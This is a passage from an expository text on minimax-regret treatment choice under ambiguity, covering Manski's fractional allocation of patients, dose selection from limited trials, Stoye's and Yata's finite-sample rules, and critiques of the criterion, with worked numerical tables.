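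The formula covers a single decision and includes no value for learning, so it would give 10 per cent even if nobody were going to record the results. A doctor might still like the figure for a separate reason, which is that it resembles a trial, and a trial would show whether the new treatment is any good.

The formula gives its least plausible results when the planner knows nothing about the new treatment. If its cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the share of patients who receive it is 1 minus the current treatment's cure rate. An untested drug would go to half of all patients if the current treatment cures half, and to 90 per cent if the current treatment cures 10 per cent. Experience may suggest that most untested drugs disappoint, but this planner, like the maximin planner, can use that judgement only to set bounds on the cure rate. The share therefore depends heavily on those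 bounds. Manski recommends starting with weak assumptions that most people accept and then adding stronger ones, so that readers can see how each one changes the result. He offers no general method for deciding where to stop.

### Curved welfare

So far welfare has been the recovery rate. If returns diminish, welfare is instead f(recovery rate), where f rises at a decreasing rate. A Bayesian planner may then begin to split people between treatments. Manski shows that the minimax-regret planner splits them for any continuous increasing f, as long as it is unclear which treatment is better.

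Minimax regret divides people between treatments because giving everyone the same treatment cannot minimize the largest regret. If everyone gets a, regret arises only in states where b is better. Moving a few patients to b reduces regret in those states and raises it only slightly above zero in states where a is better, so the largest regret falls. The same argument applies if everyone gets b.

The size of the split does change. When f is the logarithm, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. If the extreme combinations of α and β are possible, the share on b is

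δ = α_U(β_U − α_L) / [α_U(β_U − α_L) + β_U(α_U − β_L)],

where L and U mark the lower and upper bounds. In the observational example this gives 52 per cent instead of 58. For the new treatment with a cure rate in [0.45, 0.95], the share falls from 90 to 83 per cent, and in the reversed case it falls from 10 to 9.

### One patient

A doctor with one patient can't divide the patient. If the doctor must choose without randomizing, the minimax-regret choice is the treatment with the smaller maximum regret, which in the observational example is b (0.42 against 0.58 for a). When α and β can vary independently between their bounds, comparing β_U − α_L with α_U − β_L gives the same choice as comparing the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.58 for b and 0.50 for a. The doctor therefore chooses as a Bayesian with an even prior would, or a Hurwicz chooser who puts equal weight on the best and worst cases,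 so much of what is distinctive about minimax regret disappears with two treatments and one patient.

If the doctor prescribed b with probability 0.58, the expected regret before the draw would be at most 0.24, as it is for the population. After the draw, the patient takes one drug, and the largest regret is again 0.42 or 0.58. Manski's clinicians may not randomise in this way.

If a thousand doctors each apply the rule to their own patients, all of them prescribe b. The population's largest regret is then 0.42, the same as if a central planner had not diversified. Someone has to coordinate the split, so Manski looks to centralised systems such as Britain's National Health Service and the US Military Health System.

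### A dose that nobody tested

The difference between a doctor and a planner matters in a problem that drug regulators routinely create. Late-stage trials usually compare one dose of a new drug with a placebo or an established therapy. For cancer drugs, that dose is often the highest with acceptable side effects. Approval depends mainly on efficacy, which is harder to show when the same number of patients is spread over more groups, so manufacturers have little reason to test more doses. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, cites modelling which suggests that doses in some cancer immunotherapy trials could be cut by at least half without losing efficacy.

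To bound the results of an untested dose, Manski assumes that benefits and side effects rise with the dose, in this precise sense:

- A patient who stays free of the disease on some dose would also stay free of it on any higher dose.
- A patient who suffers a side effect on some dose would also suffer it on any higher dose.

Every patient then has two thresholds, the lowest dose that prevents the disease and the lowest dose that causes the side effect. With three doses (0, 1 and 2), each threshold can be any of the three or none of them, so there are sixteen types of patient. A trial of two doses restricts the shares of these types but does not determine them. The assumptions are plausible for most drugs, though they could fail if the disease and the side effects interact.

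To find the best dose, the doctor first calculates the largest possible advantage of each alternative d over each dose c. Average welfare is a weighted sum of the shares of the patient types, and the trial results and the requirement that no share be negative place linear constraints on those shares. Each comparison is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. With doses numbered 0 to T, there are T(T + 1) programmes, or six for three doses. For each dose, the doctor takes the largest advantage that any alternative has over it, then picks the dose for which this number is smallest.

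A health agency can also divide patients among the doses, so it has infinitely many options. Manski finds an exact solution for the case where there are three doses and the trial tested only doses 0 and 2. With more doses, he proposes approximating the solution by searching over a grid of possible splits.

His numerical example uses an invented population. A patient with neither disease nor side effect has a welfare of 1, which the disease lowers by 0.75 and the side effect by 0.25. Without the drug, 75 per cent of patients have the disease and none has the side effect, so average welfare is 0.44. On dose 2, 25 per cent have the disease and two thirds have the side effect, so average welfare is 0.65. On the untested dose 1, the disease rate must lie between 25 and 75 per cent and the side-effect rate between zero and two thirds. Its average welfare could be as low as 0.27, worse than no drug,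 or as high as 0.81, better than dose 2.

If the drug costs nothing, the agency gives dose 1 to a share (0.81 − 0.65)/(0.81 − 0.27) of patients, or 31 per cent with unrounded inputs, and dose 2 to the rest. The table shows how the choices change with the cost of treatment, which Manski measures in the same units as welfare.

| Cost of treatment | Doctor's dose | Doctor's largest regret | Agency's shares on doses 0, 1, 2 | Agency's largest regret |
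|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.17 | 0, 31, 69 per cent | 0.12 |
| 0.05 per unit of dose | 2 | 0.22 | 0, 40, 60 per cent | 0.13 |
| 0.10 per unit of dose | 2 | 0.27 | 0, 49, 51 per cent | 0.14 |
| 0.15 per unit of dose | 0 | 0.23 | 59, 41, 0 per cent | 0.13 |
| 0.30 for dose 2 only | 1 | 0.17 | 31, 69, 0 per cent | 0.12 |

The agency gives dose 1, the untested dose, to some patients in every row. The doctor chooses it in the last row, where dose 2 has become expensive and dose 1 is still free. A doctor limited to the two tested doses would have withheld the drug there. A maximin agency would not use dose 1 in any row, because the worst result of dose 1 is always below that of a tested dose.

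The population is invented, so we know that the true average for dose 1 is 0.54. Dose 2 is therefore the best choice in the first row, and the agency's split does about 0.03 worse. In the last row dose 1 is best, so the doctor chose correctly. With a different invented population, dose 2 might not have been best in the first row, nor dose 1 in the last.

### Treating similar people differently

Few people mind if an investor buys both stocks and bonds, but Manski reports that proposals to divide patients between treatments have been controversial. In the observational example, 42 per cent of patients get a and 58 per cent get b, although they are alike in everything the service can observe. Many people believe that the state should treat equals equally.

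Manski distinguishes two senses of equal treatment. All patients have the same chance of getting b before the draw, so the service treats them equally in that sense, but they receive different treatments afterward. In the x-pox example, giving everybody the same treatment makes patients equal in both senses and in outcome, since they all live or all die, while the even split saves half and lets the other half die. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) presents equal treatment as a deontological concern, one about the rightness of an act apart from its results, so a planner who only counts recoveries cannot take it into account.

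Democracies usually insist on equality after the draw, for instance by taxing people with the same income alike. But the United States selects people at random for tax audits, airport screening and jury service, and it used a lottery for the Vietnam draft. American states also adopt different laws, partly as experiments from which other states can learn. Manski concedes that ambiguity was not the motive for the lotteries. Most of them assign a burden that only some people need to bear, whereas nobody needs to receive the worse of two treatments.

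Randomised trials are a closer precedent because their purpose is to find out which treatment is better. Medical ethics permits them under clinical equipoise, when current knowledge does not show either treatment to be superior. Manski regards equipoise as nearly synonymous with ambiguity. But his definition of ambiguity also covers lopsided cases, such as the new treatment with a cure rate in [0.05, 0.55], where an ethics board might well doubt that equipoise holds.

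A harder problem is that the minimax-regret choice for a single patient in the observational example is b, yet the planner assigns 42 per cent of patients to a. Any of them could ask why they received a treatment that the same rule would have rejected if they had been the only patient. The planner can reply that the split protects the community from getting everybody's treatment wrong. But that protects the group, and a patient randomly assigned to a gets nothing from it beyond having had the same chance as everyone else. Whether the reply is adequate depends on whether a health service acts for a population or for each patient individually.

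A service that refuses to randomise can still use a limited form of minimax regret. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) studies rules that assign treatment by observed characteristics, so people with the same characteristics always get the same treatment. Applied to data from a US job-training experiment, its method selected substantially different people for enrolment than methods that assume the data reveal the effect exactly. These rules satisfy equal treatment in both senses, but they give up the reduction in regret that comes from splitting similar people and the evidence that a random split produces.

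### What repeated splitting teaches

The evidence a split produces is the best practical argument for diversifying. If the service chooses at random which patients get b and records who recovers, it has run a randomised trial, and after one large group of patients it can give the better treatment to everybody. A service that can't assign treatments at random is left with its wide interval, but it can't carry out Manski's split either. An ethics board that refused a trial would presumably refuse the split as well.

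Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, turned this into a procedure for successive cohorts of patients. In each period the planner calculates the range for the new treatment from everything observed so far and applies the minimax-regret formula to it, so the share of patients assigned to the new treatment changes as the range narrows.

In an invented example from his 2009 paper, students under a school district's current curriculum complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years of high school. The alternative adds a summer programme before high school starts. At first the district knows only that the average with the programme lies between 0 and 4 grades, so it enrols (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5 per cent of students. A year later, 90 per cent of them have completed the first grade. The average with the programme must therefore be between 0.9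 and 3.9, because each student can complete at most three more grades.

| Cohort | Possible average with the programme | Share enrolled | Average grades completed by the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5 per cent | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40 per cent | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50 per cent | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70 per cent | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100 per cent | 3.10 |

A maximin district would never have enrolled anybody, because the lower bound starts at 0 and, with nobody enrolled, there would have been no data to raise it. A Bayesian district with an even prior would expect an average of 2 grades and would also enrol nobody, unless it looked ahead and valued the information. The adaptive rule can't get stuck in this way, because it gives each option to some people as long as the better one is unclear.

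Manski proposed a similar arrangement for approving drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration normally makes a yes-or-no decision after fairly short trials, which often measure substitutes such as cholesterol or blood pressure instead of heart attacks and deaths. Longer trials, unlike larger ones, would correct the errors from measuring the wrong outcome, but companies and patients dislike the delay. Under his scheme, the agency would allow limited sales while long trials continued, raise the limit as evidence on the outcomes that matter accumulated, and make a final decision once there was enough evidence. Cassidy and Manski later suggested adaptive splitting for the diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis in developing countries.

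The splits are far larger than learning requires. Trials for drug approval give the new drug to two or three thousand people, while the adaptive rule may give it at once to a third of all patients, who may number in the millions. Reducing maximum regret has to justify the difference. Manski says that no cohort makes a sacrifice for later ones, since each is treated as well as possible given what the planner knows. This is true of the cohort as a whole when regret is the measure, but less clearly true of the 10 per cent who get the treatment with a cure rate in [0.05, 0.55], because the same rule, applied to any one of them alone, would have kept that person on the current treatment.

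Some ambiguity remains after any number of rounds. The procedure assumes that each cohort responds to treatment as earlier ones did, which no one can check in advance with a trial. If the outcome takes forty years to appear, two generations of patients will receive treatment before the ambiguity resolves. For some policies, dividing people does not separate the outcomes. Governments can tax carbon emitters at different rates, but everyone shares one climate, so no group experiences the result of its own policy alone.

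A planner may also care about something that trials do not reveal. The planner who gives each harm twice the weight of a benefit is an example. After a perfect trial with recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.6, moving everybody to b was worth between −0.3 and 0.1, so the minimax-regret share on b is 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. The next cohort's results will show the same two recovery rates, so the share will stay at 25 per cent. This planner will keep dividing similar people forever without learning anything that bears on the choice.

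The same happens when some people never appear in the data. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) considers trials that can observe only a share p of the population, for example because the rest never volunteer. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the lowest maximum regret a planner can achieve approaches (1 − p)/2 rather than zero as the sample grows. If a fifth of patients can't be observed, that limit is 0.1. Manski's adaptive procedure would help by drawing from all patients instead of only volunteers, but patients who don't return to have their outcomes measured would remain unobserved however many cohorts follow.

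## What should be chosen when the data are also a finite sample?

Stoye's limit of (1 − p)/2 is the regret that remains after sampling error has disappeared. Most planners have a trial with only a few dozen or a few hundred patients, so they know neither the effect of a treatment nor the exact bounds on it. The allocation formula requires those bounds.

### An estimate with two kinds of error

Suppose a teaching hospital runs a trial with 50 patients on treatment a and 50 on treatment b. A health service wants to know τ, the effect of b compared with a among all its patients. The trial measures m, the effect among the kind of patients who come to the hospital, and the service is willing to assume only that τ and m differ by at most k. The trial yields an estimate X, which varies around m with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is s:

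X ~ N(m, s²), with m − k ≤ τ ≤ m + k.

If about half the patients recover, s is about 0.1 in a trial of this size. A larger trial lowers s but does not change k.

A state is now a pair (m, τ), and a plan sets the share of patients who get b after each possible estimate. The plan's regret, averaged over the estimates, is τ × (1 − average share on b) if τ is positive and −τ × (average share on b) if τ is negative.

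No plan can guarantee a regret below k/2, however large the trial. If m is 0, τ could be k or −k, and the trial's results have the same distribution either way. A plan that puts an average share p of patients on b when m is 0 therefore has regret k(1 − p) if τ = k and kp if τ = −k. These add up to k, so at least one of them is k/2 or more. With k = 0.3, this lower bound is 0.15, or 15 lost recoveries for every hundred patients.

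### Stoye's rule

The obvious plan is to give everybody b if the estimate is positive and a if it is negative. To find its largest regret, take the states in which b is as good as the assumption allows, so that τ = m + k. The plan goes wrong there when the estimate is negative. This has probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The regret is therefore

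(m + k) × Φ(−m/s).

At m = 0 the regret equals k/2 and its slope is 1/2 − k/(s√(2π)), which is negative if k exceeds s√(π/2), or about 1.25s. The regret then rises above k/2 when m is slightly below zero, because the estimate is usually negative and the plan withholds b, even though b could still be much better. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.3, the regret reaches 0.174 when m is about −0.065.

In 2012 Stoye found a plan that avoids this by adding random noise to the estimate and following the sign of the sum. If the estimate and the noise together have standard deviation S, then S replaces s in the formula for regret, and the slope at m = 0 vanishes when S = k√(2/π). The regret has a single peak, because the logarithms of both its factors are concave. The peak is now at m = 0, so the largest regret is exactly k/2, and no plan can do better. The noise needed has variance 2k²/π − s². A planner with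 many patients does not have to draw it, and can simply treat the share of patients for whom the noisy sum would have been positive. The rule is therefore:

- If k ≤ s√(π/2), give everybody b when X is positive and a when X is negative.
- If k > s√(π/2), give b to a share Φ(X / √(2k²/π − s²)) of the patients.

With s = 0.1 and k = 0.3, k exceeds the threshold s√(π/2) = 0.125, so the service should split its patients. The square root is √(0.0573 − 0.01) = 0.217. An estimate of 0.1 gives Φ(0.1/0.217) = Φ(0.46), so about 68 per cent of patients get b.

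When k is below the threshold, following the sign is optimal for a different reason. The plan's regret then peaks at some positive value of m, say m*. Suppose the state (m*, m* + k) and its mirror image (−m*, −m* − k) are equally likely. A positive estimate makes the state with positive effects more likely, so following the sign minimizes average regret over the two states. By symmetry, that average equals the plan's peak regret. Any other plan's largest regret is at least its own average, so it cannot be lower than this peak.

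Stoye restricted effects to between −1 and 1, the range for differences in recovery rates. A planner with k of 1 or more should then ignore the trial and treat half the patients.

The table compares the two plans for k = 0.3 and trials of different sizes, again with recovery rates near one half.

| Patients on each treatment | s | Largest regret if the planner follows the sign | Largest regret under Stoye's rule |
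|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

By this measure, a planner who always follows the sign does worse when the trial is more precise. The sampling error of a small trial makes the decision partly random, which limits the damage when m is close to zero. In a precise trial, a value of m just below zero leads the planner to withhold b almost every time. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports a similar pattern for decisions that depend on whether a predicted probability passes a threshold. When the prediction model or the threshold was not the best one, the largest regret was sometimes smaller with a finite sample than with an unlimited one. The paper connects this with Manski's remark that choosing on the basis of a random sample is a form of uncontrolled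 randomisation. This is not a reason to run small trials, because a planner who follows Stoye's rule never does worse with more data, although the guarantee stops improving once k exceeds 1.25s.

### From one estimate to many

A planner often has several estimates, none of exactly the right quantity. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) solves the minimax-regret problem for this case when the effect and the expected estimates are linear functions of the unknown parameters, and the set of possible parameter values is convex and symmetric. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and symmetric if reversing every sign in a member gives a value that is also in the set.

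Yata's proof first restricts the possible states to a line between one state and its mirror image, which reduces the problem to a single unknown number. The minimax regret on any such line is a lower bound for the full problem, since the full problem includes more states. Yata then finds the line with the highest lower bound and shows that a plan that is optimal on that line has no larger regret anywhere else.

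To find the hardest line, let ω(ε) be the largest possible effect when the expected estimates, taken together as a vector, have length at most ε. Nature wants a large effect but also wants the data to mislead, so it chooses ε to maximise

ω(ε) × Φ(−ε/s).

In the hospital example, ω(ε) is k + ε. If the best ε is above zero, the planner follows the sign of a weighted sum of the estimates. If it is zero, the data are useless in the worst case, and the planner splits the patients as in Stoye's rule, with ω(0)/ω′(0) in place of k, where ω′(0) is the slope of ω at zero.

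Yata applied this to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 villages between 2005 and 2008. Officials had scored 293 nominated villages, mainly by how many children a school would serve, and the top-ranked half in each department got a school. Yata asked whether the government should also build schools in the best-scoring 20 per cent of the villages that had missed out. The data covered 23,282 children aged 5 to 12 in 287 villages.

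A school cost $4,758 per village, and a village had 416 children on average. Yata counted the expansion as worthwhile if it cost no more than $83.77 for each additional child enrolled, the figure for a comparable programme in Indonesia. A school must therefore raise enrolment by at least 13.7 percentage points. Enrolment was 49.4 per cent in the villages that qualified and 25.9 per cent in the others. The difference of 23.5 points is more than the required 13.7, but it compares villages with high scores to villages with low ones, so it may not measure the effect of a school.

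Nobody has observed the effect of a programme school in a village that scored below the cutoff. Yata therefore assumed that average enrolment, with or without a school, changes by at most C for each unit of the score. For a plausible range of C, the minimax-regret rule was not to build.

The data cannot determine C because they do not show the slope for low-scoring villages with schools. The slopes on the observed side of the cutoff give only a lower bound. Yata recommends reporting the decision for a range of values. The rule also uses very little of the data. For moderate values of C, it compares enrolment in a single village, the qualifying one nearest the cutoff, with average enrolment in the villages that might receive a school. It gives no weight to any other village. For larger values of C, the rule uses the same comparison to split the villages. Splitting begins at a smaller value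 of C when the planned expansion is wider.

The official who learns from other countries' experience with a policy also ends up relying on one neighbour. In an example that Montiel Olea and colleagues took from earlier work, the nearest country is at a distance of 7.5 and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. Another is at 7.9, with a standard error of 2.4. The ambiguity is large enough that their minimax-regret plans use only the nearest country's estimate, although the other country is almost as close and its estimate is much more precise.

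### Nothing is dominated

Discarding dominated plans removes nothing here, because every plan is undominated, or admissible. The proof by Montiel Olea and colleagues, whose paper is now in the *Review of Economic Studies*, requires normal data and an effect whose sign can remain open. In the hospital example it runs as follows:

1. Suppose plan D never does worse than plan C. Take any m strictly between −k and k, so that τ could be positive or negative.
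2. Where τ is positive, D must give b to at least as large an average share of patients as C does. Where τ is negative, D must give b to at most as large a share. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the average shares are equal.
3. This is true for every m between −k and k. With normal errors, two plans whose average shares agree throughout an interval must be the same plan, apart from data that have no chance of occurring.

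So D cannot do better than C anywhere. Under the theorem, even plans that nobody would recommend are undominated, such as giving everybody b only when the estimate is below zero. But Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that if k were 0, every plan would be dominated unless it treated everybody when the estimate is above some cutoff and nobody when it is below.

This protection from being dominated comes partly from estimates that will practically never occur. With s = 0.1, an estimate of 10 is a hundred standard deviations from zero, but a normal distribution still gives it a positive probability when m is 0. A plan that withholds b after such an estimate does slightly better than a sensible plan if m is 0 and τ is −0.3, which is enough to keep it from being dominated. The theorem can fail if the estimate's error is bounded. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 1 and k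 is also 1. Then a plan that gives b to half the patients regardless of the estimate is dominated by one that gives b to everybody when the estimate exceeds 2, to nobody when it is below −2, and to half otherwise, because the sign of the effect is certain in the first two cases.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also see some good news in the theorem, since none of the methods other econometricians have proposed is dominated. But a planner needs a stronger criterion to choose among them. Maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data, so minimax regret is the natural candidate.

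### Many plans with the same worst case

When k is less than s√(π/2), following the sign is the only minimax-regret plan. Above that threshold there are infinitely many. With k = 0.3, a plan is optimal if its regret never exceeds 0.15, which limits only the average share of patients it assigns to b at each value of m. At m = 0 the average share must be exactly one half. At m = 0.1 the effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, and any average share from 62.5 to 75 per cent keeps the regret within 0.15. At m = 0.3 any average share from 75 to 100 per cent does so. At m = 0.6 the effect is certainly at least 0.3, but an optimal plan may leave an average of up to a sixth of the patients on a.

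Stoye's rule uses some of this freedom. Suppose an unlimited trial shows that m is 0.5, so the effect lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The allocation formula for known bounds would give everybody b. Stoye's rule leaves about 2 per cent of patients on a, which is certainly worse for the population. The resulting regret is at most 0.015, far below the 0.15 that the planner cannot avoid when m is 0, so it does not stop the rule from minimising maximum regret.

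Montiel Olea and colleagues look for the plan that splits patients for the narrowest range of estimates, because officials may be reluctant to expose only part of a population to a policy. Their plan is

- nobody gets b if X is below −ρ,
- everybody gets b if X is above ρ,
- a share (X + ρ)/(2ρ) gets b if X is in between,

where ρ is the positive solution of ρ = k(2Φ(ρ/s) − 1). They prove that any other minimax-regret plan of the same general type must split patients over a wider range. The type consists of plans whose share on b rises with the estimate, symmetrically around zero and most steeply near it.

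The solution ρ is always smaller than k, so if the estimated bounds, X − k and X + k, are both positive or both negative, everybody gets the same treatment. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.3, ρ is about 0.299, and an estimate of 0.1 puts 67 per cent on b instead of 68. As the trial grows, ρ approaches k and the plan, unlike Stoye's rule, approaches the allocation formula for known bounds.

A planner could avoid splitting by using an irrelevant detail of the data, such as the fourth decimal place of the estimate, in place of a coin flip. Such a plan can come arbitrarily close to the minimax-regret guarantee, but it might give everybody b after an estimate of 0.1012 and nobody after 0.1013. Montiel Olea and colleagues see little value in it.

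They also compare plans by profiled regret, which is the largest regret for each fixed value of a quantity the data would eventually reveal, here m. The table uses s = 0.1 and k = 0.3.

| True m | Follow the sign | Stoye's rule | Least-randomising plan | Half on each, whatever the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.300 |
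| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.400 |

The least-randomising plan has lower profiled regret than Stoye's rule for every m except 0, where they tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for a wide range of k and s, though Stoye's rule can be better for small m when k is only slightly above the threshold. Always splitting the patients evenly does worse than both by this measure, although no plan dominates it in the ordinary sense.

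However, profiled regret does not rule out following the sign. The least-randomising plan lowers the largest regret near m = 0 from 0.174 to 0.150, but when m is 0.3 it has a regret of up to 0.040, while following the sign has almost none. A planner who thought values of m around 0.3 more plausible than values around zero might prefer to follow the sign.

The least-randomising plan also gives a new answer to the question of how much hidden bias a positive finding from an observational study can withstand. The usual answer is a bias as large as the estimate itself, k = X. Montiel Olea and colleagues ask how large k could be before the minimax-regret planner stops giving everybody the policy. From the equation for ρ, the answer is

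k = X / (2Φ(X/s) − 1).

An estimate of three standard errors tolerates a bias of 3.01 standard errors, practically the same as in the usual calculation. An estimate of one standard error tolerates 1.46, and an estimate of half a standard error tolerates 1.31, more than twice its size. The second calculation is therefore much more lenient with weak findings. This is because the random error in a weak estimate already provides the hedging that splitting would otherwise provide, not because the calculation places greater confidence in weak findings.

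The theorem about dominated plans also applies to an incentive, such as a subsidy, that persuades some people to take a treatment. An official has data on the treatment's effect on those people and wants to know whether a larger incentive would help the additional people it persuades. Even a plan that expands the incentive after a very negative estimate is undominated.

### Penalising large regrets

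Expected regret is the same for a certain loss of 0.15 as for an even chance of losing 0.3 or nothing. If m is 0 and τ is 0.3, following the sign gives that even chance, while always treating half gives the certain loss. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, think a planner should care about the difference. They average the square of the regret, which equals the square of the average regret plus its variance. This mean square regret is 0.045 for following the sign and 0.0225 for treating half.

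An earlier study examined the case without ambiguity, where the usual minimax-regret plan treats everybody or nobody. A small change in the estimate can switch the treatment of the whole population under such a plan, so the chance of a large loss is high. Squaring regret also describes a person who is averse to regret, in a sense that the economist Takashi Hayashi axiomatized in 2008.

Their rule gives b to a share

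exp(2aX/s) / (1 + exp(2aX/s)),

where a is a number that depends on k/s. It is 1.23 when k is 0 and falls towards zero as k grows. For k = 3s it is about 0.33. This share has a Bayesian meaning. Suppose nature tosses a fair coin between the state in which m = as and τ = as + k and its mirror image. The share on b is the probability, given the estimate, that the effect is positive. The data remain informative under this worst-case prior, whereas under Stoye's rule the worst case is m = 0, where they tell the planner nothing.

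The table gives the percentage of patients who get b under each rule when s = 0.1 and k = 0.3.

| Estimate | Stoye's rule | Least-randomising plan | Squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| 0.2 | 82 | 83 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 100 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 100 | 96 |

The three rules nearly agree when the evidence is weak and differ most at an estimate of 0.3, where the lower estimated bound is exactly zero. The rule of Kitagawa and colleagues never gives everybody the same treatment, however strong the evidence. Even when k is 0, so that the trial was in exactly the right population, an estimate of one standard error still leaves 8 per cent of patients on a. The only uncertainty in that case is sampling error, so the split reflects only an aversion to variable regret. A service that cares only about the expected number of recoveries has no reason to split patients this way.

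### What researchers do

Economists often give policy advice but rarely use these rules. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) examined 471 empirical papers published in American Economic Association journals between 2015 and 2025 and found that 321 made at least one policy recommendation. Opocher considers the theory mature but the practical use of fractional allocations very limited, since it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a whole population to treatments at random. Opocher has also written an R package that shows how different recommendations from the same study would perform.

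In practice, planners often use a hypothesis test instead, adopting a new policy only if it shows a statistically significant benefit. Opocher reports a result that Aleksey Tetenov derived in 2012 for problems without ambiguity. Requiring significance at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test is the minimax choice of a planner who weighs the regret from adopting a bad policy about 102 times as heavily as the regret from missing a good one. At the 1 per cent level the ratio is about 970, and few officials would defend either weighting.

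The choice among these rules matters most when s and k are of similar size. If k is small compared with s, following the sign is optimal and splitting is unnecessary. If the sample is so large that ambiguity is the only real problem, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends estimating the bounds and using the solution for known bounds.

A planner may refuse to split patients between treatments because splitting treats similar people differently. This refusal raises the largest regret only slightly when the trial is small, but by more when the evidence is more precise. With 50 patients on each treatment and k = 0.3, following the sign raises the largest regret from 0.15 to 0.17. With 5,000 on each, the largest regret rises to 0.27.

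## What is odd about minimax regret itself?

Minimax regret measures each option against the others on offer, so its choice between two of them can depend on what else was available.

### An extra option

Suppose there are two states and a planner must apply one policy to everybody. Policy A yields welfare of 5 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, written (5, 3), and policy B yields (2, 5). The planner then hears of a policy C that yields (0, 9).

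| Policy | Welfare | Regrets without C | Largest | Regrets with C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| B | (2, 5) | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 9) | | | 5 and 0 | 5 |

Adding C to the list of options switches the planner's choice from A to B, even though nobody gets C.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He relied on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option a chooser would reject from a small set should not become the choice from a larger set containing it. Maximin satisfies the principle, since the worst results of A and B are 3 and 2 whatever else is on the list. So does the Bayesian rule, even for a Bayesian who minimises expected regret. An option's expected regret is the average of the best available welfare minus the option's own average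 welfare, and the first term is the same for every option, so it cannot change their order. Minimax regret can violate the principle because it uses the largest regret instead of the average.

A Bayesian prefers A to B if the probability of state 2 is below 0.6. Adding C therefore moves the planner from A to B as if the planner had raised that probability above 0.6, although C's existence is no evidence about the state.

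*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) includes an axiom for regret-based choice under which an added option changes nothing unless it is strictly the best in some state. Plainly inferior options therefore don't affect the choice, but a poorly understood treatment has a wide range of possible outcomes and could easily be the best in some state.

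Maximin has a different drawback: it violates the independence axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. Minimax regret satisfies that axiom when the planner mixes every option on the list with the same extra option, because the extra option then cancels out of every regret.

### Splitting among three or more

A planner who can divide people between policies gives B to 40 per cent of them when only A and B are available. The table shows how the shares change when C is also available and yields 0 in state 1 and various amounts in state 2.

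| Welfare from C in state 2 | Share on A | Share on B | Share on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C not available | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | |
| 6 | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 0 |
| 7 | 56 per cent | 0 | 44 per cent |
| 9 | 45 per cent | 0 | 55 per cent |

In the original example, where C yields 9, mixing removes the reversal. An even mix of A and C yields (2.5, 6), which is better than B in both states, so nobody gets B. But if C yields 6, adding it as an option moves a fifth of the population from A to B, even though nobody gets C. B is then the most common policy, but if C's yield rises to 7, nobody gets B.

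With two treatments, the rule always splits people between them if it is unclear which is better. Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that with three or more undominated treatments, the rule may give everybody the same one. For example, a current treatment might cure 40 per cent of patients, while some untested drugs could each cure anywhere from none to all, independently of the others.

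| Number of untested drugs | Share on the current treatment | Share on each untested drug | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 per cent | 0.50 |
| 3 | 100 per cent | 0 | 0.60 |

With several untested drugs, the state that matters most is one in which a single drug cures everybody and the others cure nobody. Spreading the patients evenly over two drugs then cures half of them, which is better than the current 40 per cent. Spreading them over three cures only a third, so the planner returns everybody to the current treatment. (If the current treatment cured exactly half, many splits between it and two untested drugs would tie, a simple case of the non-uniqueness that Montiel Olea and colleagues found with finite samples.)

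So after hearing of a third drug, with no news about the other two, the planner switches from treating everybody with untested drugs to treating nobody with them. This helps the rule in one respect. Giving an untested drug to most patients looked implausible earlier, and the rule does so here only if the planner counts very few candidates. A laboratory has thousands, and with that many the rule makes the same choice as maximin. But the choice then depends on how many candidates the planner decides to count.

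### May the menu matter?

One defence is that what a person gives up rightly depends on which options were available. An official who passed over C and finds that state 2 is true has missed out on a welfare of 9, and will have to answer for it.

The example casts doubt on this defence. Moving from A to B gains 2 units in state 2 and loses 3 in state 1, with or without C. Adding C leaves both A and B 4 units further short of the best option in state 2, and under minimax regret the 2-unit gain then outweighs the 3-unit loss. That makes sense for someone who finds each further unit of shortfall harder to bear than the one before, but not for a planner who counts every recovery equally.

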